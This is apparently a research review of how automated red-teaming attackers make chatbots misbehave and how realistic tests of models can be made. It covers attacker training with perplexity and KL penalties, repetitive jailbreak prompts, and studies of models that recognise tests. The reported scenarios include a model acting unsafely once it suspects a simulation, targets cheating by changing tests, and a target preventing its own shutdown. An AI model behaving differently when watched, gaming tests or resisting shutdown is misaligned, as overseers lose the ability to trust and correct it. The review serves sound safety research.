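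The researchers then used human ratings to set stricter limits on which words the program could swap, and added a grammar checker. Accuracy at spotting the altered sentences fell to 58.8%. The attack's success rate also fell, from 86.6% to 10.6% on the same reviews and by more than 70 percentage points on each of five sets of texts. Most of the earlier successes had depended on changes that the stricter rules didn't allow.

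They also found that one attack had appeared to beat another only because its rules about acceptable changes were looser. When both followed the same rules, the supposedly weaker search method did slightly better. In red teaming, too, a higher success rate may only mean that an attacker has more freedom to write strange prompts. In the GBRT study, the RL baseline wrote the most coherent prompts and succeeded with 11% of them, while the realism-loss version succeeded with 86%. The human-written prompts succeeded 3% of the time. More natural prompts aren't always less successful, however, since the realism-loss version wrote more coherent prompts than the plain version and also succeeded more often.

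In a much larger survey, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people judge reviews altered by nine attacks. People suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of these texts and 21.43% of the untouched originals. The researchers sensibly treat the second figure as the target, but people suspected 46.5% of the texts from even the best attack.

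Their survey gives some support for asking raters about clarity, as the EvoTox study does. People suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they found "very clear", which is close to the rate for real reviews. So among texts damaged by word swaps, those that were easier to understand also seemed more human. This may not hold for modern attacker models, which can write very clear messages that still don't sound like a user.

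When people compared altered texts with their originals, they reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, whereas an automatic checker found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that such a checker can't replace human readers, which seems right. They also report, with some surprise, that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than of texts in which they saw none (73.0%).

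That second result may be reversed. The survey asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a "yes" meant that the grammar was good. If the published columns record answers to that question, people suspected 73.0% of the ungrammatical texts and 44.6% of the grammatical ones, as one would expect. This reading would also explain why the attacks with the fewest and the most errors in the published results swap places depending on whether people saw the texts alone or alongside the originals.

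In NaturalAdversaries, Gabriel and colleagues wrote new examples instead of altering existing ones. The method whose hate-speech examples people found most natural fooled the target classifier 21% of the time. TextFooler, an attack that swaps in words of similar meaning, scored lower for naturalness (53%) but fooled the classifier 69% of the time.

Their data also show that the human ranking of methods can change with the task. On hate speech, people found TextFooler's examples much more natural than HotFlip's. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, HotFlip scored higher, 64% to 57%. If human rankings can reverse like this, testers can't assume that agreement between perplexity and ratings on one kind of prompt will hold for another.

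### Whole conversations

Studies that report both perplexity and human ratings for adversarial conversations are hard to find. Researchers who test attackers over several turns tend to report one or the other, and when they use human judges, they usually ask about something other than naturalness.

*There are Levels to It* reports average perplexities from 6.9 to 21.0 for ten attack methods in conversations of up to 30 steps. The researchers take the low values of their own main method as a sign of fluent writing. One version of that method averages 7.2, but the other averages 13.3, which is higher than four of the seven rival methods. The main text includes no human ratings of naturalness and no perplexity for comparable messages from real users. Without either, a reader can't tell whether text with a perplexity of 6.9 is more natural than text with a perplexity of 21.0 or just more formulaic.

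*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) reports human judgements but no perplexities. Its attacker holds three-turn conversations that can include images. Trained experts read 1,000 of these and judged only whether each one broke a content policy, which 27.4% did. The five annotators in *AgenticRed* (2026) likewise judged only whether attacks had succeeded. The judges in both studies could also have said whether a real user might write such messages. This would have added little work in *FERRET*, where the experts were already reading the conversations.

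The older GBRT result can't fill this gap. Its five methods produced text ranging from coherent English to near gibberish, and their log perplexities spanned 6.5. The ten methods in *There are Levels to It* span only about 1.1 on the same logarithmic scale, although the comparison is rough because the scoring models may differ. Perplexity and human ratings may well both rank gibberish below a coherent sentence, yet give different rankings for two attackers that both write good English.

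## What happens when an attacker model is trained to keep perplexity low

Most perplexity figures in red-teaming papers are calculated after training, from what the finished attacker model wrote. Some researchers include perplexity in the training, as Wichers and colleagues did with their realism loss. The attacker writes a message, the target model replies, and a program calculates a reward that is higher if the reply is unsafe and if the message was predictable. Training then makes high-reward messages more likely.

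Low perplexity is harder to interpret once an attacker has been trained to produce it. In text that wasn't optimised for perplexity, a very high score often indicates broken grammar, so the score gives some information about quality. An attacker rewarded for low perplexity will drift towards any text that has it, including copied messages, stock phrases and repetition. If it drifts far enough, it reaches the likelihood trap, where people's ratings fall as text becomes more predictable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

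The measure of bad behaviour can fail in the same way. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to find single user prompts that trigger odd or dangerous replies from open-weight models. A judge model checked the replies against a list of yes-or-no questions, and the search often exploited gaps in the list. An early version for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. People labelled transcripts the search found, and an AI agent revised the questions until the judge's labels matched theirs. A perplexity reward needs a similar check, though its main gaps are already known.

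### Perplexity rewards and KL penalties

Let p be the distribution of the attacker's messages and p₀ the reference model, whose probabilities go into the reward. A pure perplexity reward minimises the average surprise of the attacker's messages,

E[ −ln p₀(x) ]

where x is a message drawn from p. The best solution is to send the single most likely message every time, just as the best-scoring text generator in Franca and Tong's analysis always writes the same sequence. Adding a reward r(x) for bad replies doesn't bring back any variety. Each message then has one total score, r(x) + γ ln p₀(x), where γ is the weight on predictability, and the attacker gets the highest average by always sending the message with the highest total.

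Length matters too. A reward based on total surprise favours short messages, while one based on perplexity favours long, repetitive text.

A KL penalty is a cost for departing from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖p₀) = E[ ln p(x) − ln p₀(x) ] = E[ −ln p₀(x) ] − H(p)

The first part is the average surprise again. H(p) is the entropy of the attacker's messages, so the attacker can reduce the penalty either by writing more predictably or by varying its messages more. The penalty is zero only when p equals p₀, which means that the attacker writes every message exactly as often as the reference model would. With a reward for bad replies and a weight β on the penalty, the best attacker has the same form as the aligned models that Tan and colleagues studied:

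p(x) = p₀(x) × exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

Z is again a constant. Probability shifts from less successful messages to more successful ones, but every message the reference model might write keeps some probability.

Suppose only three objections are possible in the leap-year conversation. The table shows how often each attacker would send each one if the reward is the chance that the chatbot gives in, and γ and β are both 0.2.

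| Objection | Probability under p₀ | Chatbot gives in | Perplexity reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 0.5 | 10% | 0% | 15.0% |
| "My teacher said 365." | 0.3 | 40% | 0% | 40.5% |
| "That's wrong. Admit it." | 0.2 | 50% | 100% | 44.5% |

With the perplexity reward, the third objection scores slightly higher than the next best, 0.18 to 0.16, and the attacker sends only that one. An attacker trained with the KL penalty keeps using all three objections. If the chatbot never gave in, the perplexity-trained attacker would always ask "Are you sure?" and the KL-trained attacker would use the three objections in the same proportions as the reference model.

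Perez and colleagues used a KL penalty in red teaming in 2022 and said it was meant to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward text. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls the penalty common practice, but says its purpose is to keep the messages close to natural language and avoid gibberish. Both descriptions are right, because the penalty's formula contains a term for each purpose.

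Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, gave the two terms separate weights. Their attackers look for a prompt x that makes a target model m produce a chosen reply y, and they maximise

E[ ln pₘ(y | x) ] + β₁ H(p) − β₂ E[ −ln pₘ(x) ]

The first term rewards success, the second variety and the third fluency. If both weights are 1, the expression equals ln pₘ(y) − D( p ‖ pₘ(x | y) ). The best attacker therefore writes each prompt x with probability pₘ(x | y), which is how often x would come before the reply y in text generated by the target model. This is an attractive definition of a natural test because it favours the prompts most likely to have led to the failure. But the probabilities come from the target model, so the prompts they favour may differ from what users write.

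### Why attackers still settle on one pattern

In practice, a KL penalty often fails to preserve variety, partly because it grows slowly as the attacker narrows its range of messages. If an attacker keeps only a fraction s of the messages that the reference model would write, and sends those in their usual proportions, the penalty is −ln s. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the reference model's questions is about being invisible. An attacker that sends only those questions has a penalty of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, a gain of 0.92 in average reward is enough to offset it.

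The attacker that kept asking about invisibility did have a KL penalty. Perez and colleagues weighted the penalty by α and the loss for drawing offensive replies by 1 − α. They tried α values of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, and the questions about invisibility came from the attacker trained at 0.3. At 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as varied as those of the paid human adversaries and about as good at drawing offensive replies, so a fairly small change in α had a large effect. The penalty kept the attacker close to a reference model that had already been fine-tuned on questions that drew offensive replies, so it did not necessarily keep the attacker's questions close to those of ordinary users.

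Other researchers reward variety directly. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed such a reward, the attacker produced only a very narrow set of prompts. One of them repeated "would you" over and over, and the target, GPT-2-xl, did the same in reply.

Li and colleagues saw a milder collapse with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of prompts to train the attacker to favour the more successful one. Despite DPO's built-in KL penalty, some attackers learned mainly to write "repeat after me" followed by the text they were meant to elicit. The researchers then trained further attackers in sequence and penalised each one for prompts that the earlier ones were likely to write.

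The table gives their results for getting a Llama model to continue with a particular passage. Success is the log probability of that passage, so values closer to zero are better.

| Attacker | Average success | Best of several tries | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| First (DPO only) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Third | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
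| Fourth | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four together | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO improved average success but cut the entropy by more than half. The later attackers used other strategies, such as starting with a table of facts or with text that leads naturally into the passage. The four attackers together were less successful on average than the first, but their best attempts were better. The entropy of 1.432 is the average of the four attackers' separate entropies, so it probably understates their combined variety.

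Random spelling mistakes raise entropy, so higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more natural prompts. In this experiment, the researchers gave variety six times the weight of fluency. In a separate test on jailbreaking, one of the later attackers wrote prompts with misspellings such as "exaclly".

### ASTPrompter's Reddit conversations

ASTPrompter, the attacker built by Hardy and colleagues, has an explicit perplexity reward. In outline, the reward for a message is

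R = α × (unsafety of the reply) + ζ × (unsafety of message and reply together) − γ × (log perplexity of the message)

The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 produces the unsafety scores. At γ = 0.25, cutting a message's perplexity by a factor of 2.7 raises the attacker's reward as much as adding 0.25 to the weighted unsafety scores.

During training, the attacker writes two candidate messages at each point in a conversation, and the target replies to both. Training then shifts the attacker towards the message with the higher reward. It also limits how far the attacker can move from its starting model, which gives ASTPrompter some protection against collapse besides the perplexity reward.

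The researchers tested the attacker on Reddit conversations that the classifier had rated safe. The attacker and the target, both based on Llama 3.1 8B without chat training, took turns continuing the conversation for three rounds. For comparison, they replaced the attacker with an untuned copy of the model, a copy fine-tuned on a collection of prompts known to produce toxic text, and an earlier attack program called AdvPrompter. They also used human-written messages from BAD, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The perplexity column gives the exponential of the mean log perplexity.

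| Source of the messages | Mean log perplexity | Perplexity | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 3.07 | 21.5 | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.53 | 34.0 | 7.4% |
| ASTPrompter (γ = 0.25) | 3.67 | 39.1 | 39.0% |
| BAD (human-written) | 4.28 | 71.9 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.42 | 82.7 | 5.7% |

ASTPrompter drew unsafe replies 15 times as often as the untuned model. ASTPrompter's perplexity was also 82% higher, a difference of 0.6 on the log scale, although Hardy and colleagues describe the change as almost none. Two of the four baselines had lower perplexity than ASTPrompter, although they write that it beat all the baselines on likelihood. Its perplexity was less than half of AdvPrompter's.

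The perplexity reward seems to have limited how far perplexity rose while the rest of the reward pushed the attacker towards unsafe replies. It did not make these messages unusually predictable. The most predictable ASTPrompter message had a perplexity of 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the untuned model, so there is little sign that the attacker learned to copy or repeat itself. That could still happen with a larger γ or longer training.

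When the researchers varied γ between 0 and 1, attackers with a low γ drew more unsafe replies, but their messages had higher perplexity. Yet among the messages from any one source, those with lower perplexity drew unsafe replies more often. The two findings are compatible because the first compares whole attackers and the second compares individual messages, as in the reversal that Tan and colleagues found. Perhaps an attacker draws more unsafe replies by choosing unusual subjects, while its most improbable messages often fail because they are garbled or off topic.

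### Likely according to the target model

The target model, Llama, computed all these perplexities, so they measure how likely Llama is to write the messages, not how likely users are to type them. Perplexity also tends to be lower when the scoring model is from the same family as the model that wrote the text. When Hardy and colleagues paired attackers and targets from four model families, the Qwen attacker's messages had a perplexity of 3.2 against a Qwen target and between 8.8 and 12.2 against the other three. The conversations also differed, so the scoring model may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a tester could make the same attacker look much more natural by choosing a different target.

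The human-written BAD messages had higher perplexity than the text of three of the four machine sources, so by this measure people wrote less naturally than an untuned Llama. But the two kinds of text aren't closely comparable. The researchers sampled the BAD messages from the existing collection and had the target continue them, starting with one turn of a conversation and then adding a second and a third. The machine sources wrote new messages to follow the Reddit conversations, with sampling settings that favour probable words, which lowers perplexity.

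The same Reddit threads contain the comments that people posted next, which would have been a better human benchmark. The researchers could have scored them with the same model. If those comments had averaged, say, 3.7, ASTPrompter's 3.67 would have been good evidence that its messages were about as predictable as human ones.

Hardy and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that fluency and likelihood "are not the same concept", citing the high perplexity of the human messages as an example. They report no human ratings of the attacker's messages, so their results don't show whether a Reddit user would find them natural. They also don't measure how varied the messages are, though they mention that the attacker kept returning to politics, sexual content and profanity, and that at least one of these had usually appeared by the third turn.

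They also ran a first test of whether low-perplexity messages are useful for safety training. They trained GPT-2 to prefer an untuned model's text to the attacker's, and its average unsafety score against a related attacker fell from 0.160 to 0.076. This shows that such messages can help, but they did not test high-perplexity messages, which might have worked just as well.

### One complaint in every conversation

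*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) described EMBER, a method for training attackers over several turns. One of its tests closely resembles the leap-year example. After the chatbot correctly answers a user's factual question, the attacker has one or two messages to make it take the answer back. The reward depends on how probable the attacker has made a phrase such as "I made a mistake". The training used 73 questions from a published benchmark and had no KL penalty.

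At first, attackers that could send two messages sent the same one twice, and the chatbot repeated itself too. The researchers fixed this by penalising word sequences that one message shared with the next. The penalty only compared messages within the same conversation, so an attacker could still use the same wording in all 73 conversations without being penalised.

The one-message attacker settled on roughly one kind of message for each target model. Against Qwen3-8B, every message began "Wait a minute—you just said", followed by an accusation and a demand to admit the mistake. These messages succeeded 51.6% of the time, while the benchmark's fixed objections never succeeded against that model. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker always said that the answer was wrong and told the chatbot to acknowledge the mistake. Against Mistral, it always stated a wrong answer in the same format as the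 right one. The benchmark's objections were more varied, with 37% of the form "But, isn't…", 31% starting with "Really?" and 17% asking whether the chatbot was sure.

Individual EMBER conversations can look quite convincing. In one, the chatbot correctly names Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open. The user is confused, claims to have checked three sources, and no longer trusts the chatbot. In the next message the user insists that the official website names Alexander Zverev, and the chatbot apologises and invents a score for Zverev's victory. People do argue like this, but a reader who saw dozens of conversations with the same indignant "Wait" would soon suspect a machine. Perplexity scored one conversation at a time would miss this repetition, and so would raters who each judged a single conversation. Huang and colleagues report neither perplexity nor ratings of naturalness.

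The missing KL penalty may have contributed to the loss of variety, but the attackers trained by Perez and colleagues and by Li and colleagues also became repetitive with a penalty. Huang and colleagues sampled the training messages at a very high temperature, which makes less probable words more common, but this didn't prevent the repetition either. They found, however, that attackers trained on a single question each settled on different patterns, so a tester can get some variety by training several. Another attacker, trained only to imitate users in 140,000 real chatbot conversations, wrote more varied messages but succeeded about 10% of the time.

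An attacker that settles on one pattern can still be useful. If a developer wants to know whether indignation can make a chatbot abandon a correct answer, one complaint that reliably does so is enough. But the same 73 conversations would be a poor basis for estimating how often real users run into the problem.

### Other ways to keep prompts ordinary

Attacker models may turn to strange wording partly because ordinary wording rarely leads to any reward. If an ordinary prompt makes a chatbot misbehave in one reply out of 10,000, a sample of 100 replies will nearly always contain no misbehaviour. A slightly better prompt then gets the same reward as a slightly worse one, so training can't favour it.

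Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this in June 2025 with its propensity bound. A summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes the bound as a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's replies meet a written description of a behaviour. Schwettmann (2025) explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the method samples from a separate "proposal" model to provide a smoother reward.

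A standard bound of this type shows how that can work. Let p be the target model and q a proposal model that writes only replies with the behaviour in question. Then

ln P(behaviour | x) ≥ E[ ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x) ]

where y is a reply drawn from q. In the simplest case q always writes the same reply, so ln q is zero, and the inequality means that the behaviour is at least as common as that one reply. If a new wording of the prompt raises the reply's probability from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000, the lower limit rises tenfold. A sample of 100 replies would probably contain no misbehaviour before or after the change.

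The bound applies to the target's replies, so the attacker can still use odd prompts. It helps naturalness indirectly, because an ordinary prompt can earn some reward before it has ever worked. According to the summary, attackers trained this way found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

The prompts in WeirdChat, which includes over 1,300 patterns of behaviour, can also look ordinary. In one, a user who has been scrubbing kitchen tiles for three hours asks for the best grout cleaner, and the chatbot makes a sexual advance. The question is ordinary, but the user also mentions being on hands and knees, "a total mess" and "getting so dirty", and a suspicious reader might wonder whether the search favoured those details.

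Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of user queries instead of exact wordings. They do this because optimising a prompt tends to produce strings that real users are unlikely to write, while a category can be broad enough to come up in real use. Searching by category should also put less optimisation pressure on the wording of any one query, though a category can still be rare.

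A prompt may look natural even though hardly anybody would send it. Schwettmann says Transluce's own methods find situations that might trigger a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring the behaviour on real user data where testers have access to it, and building realistic simulated users to compare models.

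## Judging the realism of a whole conversation

A conversation can seem artificial even when every message in it could have come from a real user. Suppose the user in the leap-year conversation says that a teacher gave the answer as 365, and two messages later complains that the pupils in "my class" will be confused. Or suppose the user is mildly doubtful in one message and threatens legal action in the next. Each message is fluent and about as predictable as one written by a person. A scoring model that takes the earlier turns into account may assign "my class" a slightly lower probability, but two words among dozens have little effect on the average score. Someone reading the whole conversation would notice that the user's story had changed, and might doubt that anyone would threaten to sue over a question about leap years.

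Scores for single messages tend to miss the user's motive, the pace of escalation, consistency between turns, and whether the situation is plausible. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between the realism of single messages and that of whole conversations. They trained small language models to play customers in a telecom company's support chat, then trained classifiers to tell simulated text from real text. A version of Gemma, a small Google model, was the best simulator when writing single messages that followed a real conversation. The classifier was right only 63.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Gemma generated whole conversations, the classifier was right 98.6% of the time, and people found the conversations less realistic than those generated by two other small models.

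Small clues add up over a long conversation, but they probably explain only part of the jump in accuracy. If a classifier were right about 63.6% of messages and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over nine customer messages would be right about 80% of the time. Some of the remaining gap may come from the support agent's messages, because Gemma wrote those too.

### Models that recognise a test

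Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test and not in real use, has made realism matter more, because a model that behaves well only when it spots a test will look safer than it is. A model can also look less safe than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

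In one study, 12 models classified transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked directly, as these were, may not do so unprompted.

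It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. On *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, which includes hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but an obviously dangerous task could also prompt both suspicion and a refusal. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, but it decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

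*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments with mixed results. Altering models' internal sense of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and not always for the better. In other experiments, adding or removing remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models changed their answers little or not at all.

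Even the possibility that a model has recognised a test can spoil it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

### Petri and the realism win rate

Much of the recent work on realism uses Petri, an open-source tool for testing models automatically. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a seed, which is a short description of a scenario. An attacker model, called the auditor, plays the user and simulates anything else the target model deals with, such as files and command output. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added features to make the tests harder for the target to recognise.

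*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures Petri's realism with a different kind of judge, which reads one transcript from a test and one from real use and ranks them by realism. The judge repeats this with many real transcripts. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it ranks the test as more realistic. A rate near 50% suggests that the judge can't tell the two apart, and a rate near zero means that the test is easy to spot.

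The researchers began with five coding scenarios that tempt a model to cheat by changing a test its program can't pass. Ordinary Petri audits had an average win rate of 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions an assistant receives), real tool definitions and real code to work with. The target didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic versions.

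Real materials did little to make an implausible situation seem realistic. In another scenario, the target learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and believable raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

### Better opening messages

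Ordinary chat has no code or tools to copy, so its realism depends more on the user's messages. In a companion experiment from 2026, researchers gave Petri's auditor a prompt generator, a separate model that writes user messages. They used Llama 3.1 405B without chat training and showed it many real messages paired with descriptions. The auditor described a user message, received several versions from the generator, and picked one.

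The experiment covered five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The leap-year conversation also tests for this. The researchers ran ten audits of each scenario, with up to 30 turns per audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the audits with 25 real ChatGPT conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation.

The generator raised the average win rate from 23% to 47%, close to an even split, when the judge saw only the first message, but did not improve it when the judge saw the whole conversation.

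To find out why, the researchers looked at the judge's explanations when it correctly picked out the audit. Unnatural user behaviour came up less often once the auditor had the generator. The remaining problems were that the scenarios were harmful and that the story arcs and patterns of escalation didn't seem real.

When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it still often cited the harmful situation, but it rarely cited unnatural behaviour or an artificial story. Harm is therefore a poor clue, since real people also bring harmful subjects to chatbots. Artificial escalation seems more likely to be a real difference, provided that the judge's stated reasons drove its choice. This would make sense, because an auditor has a goal and a limited number of turns, so it has reason to push towards that goal in each message, while a real user may drift off topic, calm down or lose interest.

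Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real conversations and found that it also tended to pick the harmful one as the test. Gemini 3 Pro did this less. A red-teaming study therefore needs real hostile conversations for comparison, whether the judge is a model or a human.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had more success by working on every turn. Their auditor drafts four versions of each action, and a copy of the target model criticises each one. The auditor rewrites it, twice over, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. This raised the win rate for all four target models:

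| Target model | Ordinary Petri | With revision of every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The targets also voiced suspicion less often after the revisions, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. This makes it less likely that the revisions merely matched the judge's preferences.

The revised audits were longer, more gradual and less blunt, and the models behaved differently in them. Sonnet 4.6 often refused when the auditor stated a harmful aim openly, but went along when the auditor introduced the harm gradually during routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic versions, partly because they lacked the abrupt provocations that had led it to take drastic steps. The pace of escalation can therefore change a test's result as well as how realistic it looks.

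The drawback was that the auditor drifted away from the scenario it was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took account of the test's specific aim, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. A user who never disputes the chatbot's answer may be very realistic, but the conversation can't show whether the chatbot would give in.

### Continuing a real conversation

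A tester can continue a real user's session instead of inventing a plausible user. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real sessions in which people worked with a coding assistant. A model chose a natural place to cut each session, and an auditor continued from there in the user's style for up to three exchanges, steering towards one of three situations. In one, the user only asks questions, and the audit tests whether the assistant changes files anyway. Running the audits on three target models produced 900 in total.

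The researchers checked the realism of 90 audits that continued ten of the sessions. A judge compared each audit with 30 other real sessions, ten of which contained misbehaviour by the assistant, so that the judge couldn't identify an audit by misbehaviour alone. The researchers ran the same comparison on the original sessions and on Petri audits built from scratch.

| Transcript | Realism win rate |
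|---|---|
| Original session | 0.43 |
| Continuation of that session | 0.42 |
| Audit built from scratch | 0.29 |

The right benchmark is 0.43, this judge's result on transcripts that are certainly real. The continuations came within 1.2 percentage points of it, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points below to 1.5 above. Cutting both kinds of transcript to the same length made almost no difference (0.44 against 0.45). No target said outright that it was in a test. A scan for suspicion found five uncertain cases in the 900 audits and one in the 100 real sessions.

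These are good results, but the comparison was fairly easy for the auditor. Each continuation included the real opening, so the judge read a good deal of genuine text whatever the auditor added. Differences between the ten sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates, as one would expect if the openings mattered most. A harder test would compare only the auditor's messages with what the same user really wrote next. DeepSeek V4 Flash also served as both auditor and judge.

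As with the revised Petri audits, realism sometimes interfered with the test. One scenario depended on the assistant finding a colleague's login details. In several runs, the assistant never used a command that would have revealed them, and the auditor didn't force the discovery.

A tester could use the same method for the leap-year conversation by cutting a real chat just after the chatbot explains February and letting the attacker write the user's objection. The real messages would already establish the user's spelling, mood and reason for asking, so the attacker would only have to match them.

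### When people, classifiers and a model judge disagree

Veyret and colleagues measured the same customer conversations in several ways and got conflicting results. Besides using the classifiers, they had 16 volunteers from their company read pairs of conversations and choose the one that seemed more authentic. They turned the 333 votes into Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a higher rating means more wins against strong opponents. They also had gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that was one of the simulators, rate how coherent the customer was out of 5.

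| Source of the conversation | Realism according to people (Elo) | Classifier accuracy | Coherence according to gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 1111 | – | 4.52 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on real chats | 1103 | 97.7% | 4.82 |
| Llama 1B, trained on real chats | 992 | 99.8% | 4.77 |
| Gemma 270M, trained on real chats | 947 | 98.6% | 4.43 |
| gpt-4o-mini, instructed but not trained | 845 | 100% | 4.98 |

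People rated Qwen's conversations almost exactly as realistic as the real ones. Qwen's Elo rating was eight points below that of real customers, which by the usual formula means it would win 49% of comparisons with them. If the votes were evenly spread, each pairing received only about 33, so a modest preference could have gone unnoticed. Still, people had great trouble telling the two apart, while the classifier did so correctly 97.7% of the time.

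One explanation is that people miss real differences. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled conversations, while the volunteers had seen three real examples before they started. The classifier could have learned that simulated customers say thank you slightly too often, which nobody could tell from a single pair. It could also combine weak evidence from several messages. It was right 77.9% of the time on single messages from Qwen, and a majority vote over nine such messages would be right about 97% of the time if the errors were independent.

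Variety also matters. Veyret and colleagues suggest that each simulated conversation may be plausible even though the collection doesn't represent real customers. Kang and colleagues explain how a simulator can exploit judges who see one reply at a time. Its best strategy is to always send the reply that seems most human. Real people's replies vary, so some will seem less human and lose to the simulator's. A classifier that learns from the whole collection can detect the lack of variety.

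The other explanation is that the classifiers rely on features that have nothing to do with how customers behave. For example, the company had replaced names and contact details to protect privacy, and simulated replacements might differ trivially from the real ones. In one of the study's experiments, a model translated all the conversations into polite English, which should remove most slang and spelling mistakes. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was still right 96.1% of the time, down from 97.5%. Style was evidently not the main clue, but the translations may have preserved other irrelevant clues, such as odd names.

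Both explanations could be partly true, and the study can't separate them. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A tester looking for failures that customers might encounter can ignore a quirk in the phone numbers, but a developer training a chatbot on simulated users can't. Kang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that can tell simulated users from real ones may learn to improve only for the simulated ones, and any reliable clue, however trivial, would be enough for it to tell them apart.

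The ratings from gpt-4o-mini are harder to defend as a measure of realism. It rated three of the four simulators as more coherent than real customers and gave its own conversations the highest scores, but people judged those the least realistic. Veyret and colleagues suspect that the model gives higher scores to its own writing, and note that the privacy changes may have made the real conversations less coherent. Even an accurate coherence score would be a poor guide to realism, because real customers forget what they were asked and change the subject.

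### What a simulator's own probabilities reveal

A tester with access to a simulator's probabilities can look for missing variety more directly. Kang and colleagues describe a model without chat training as a persona mixture, because it learned from text by a great many people. In effect, it guesses who might be speaking and continues as one of them. For a conversation c and a next message u,

p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) × p(z | c)

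where the sum runs over possible speakers z, each with a personality, a mood and aims. Chat training gives a model one consistent voice, which helps an assistant and limits a simulator.

If a simulator matched people exactly, real messages and its own would have the same perplexity on average, since both would come from the same distribution. The researchers calculated both figures for chat models and their base versions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

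| Conversations | Chat version: human messages | Chat version: its own | Base version: human messages | Base version: its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 32.2 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| WildChat (users and ChatGPT) | 5.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| LMSYS (users and various chatbots) | 12.6 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Booking hotels and restaurants | 20.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Planning a trip | 57.3 | 2.5 | 12.3 | 8.1 |

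The chat version gives its own messages lower scores than human messages because it writes within a narrow range and people often write outside it. Its low scores are therefore not evidence that its messages are natural, as was also the case with Qwen3-14B's Reddit comments.

The researchers describe the base versions as close to parity, which is fair for Reddit but generous for WildChat, where the base version's own messages had nearly twice the perplexity of human ones. This may be partly because base models sometimes stray from the subject. Even equal perplexities wouldn't prove a match, as the "Friends" scripts showed.

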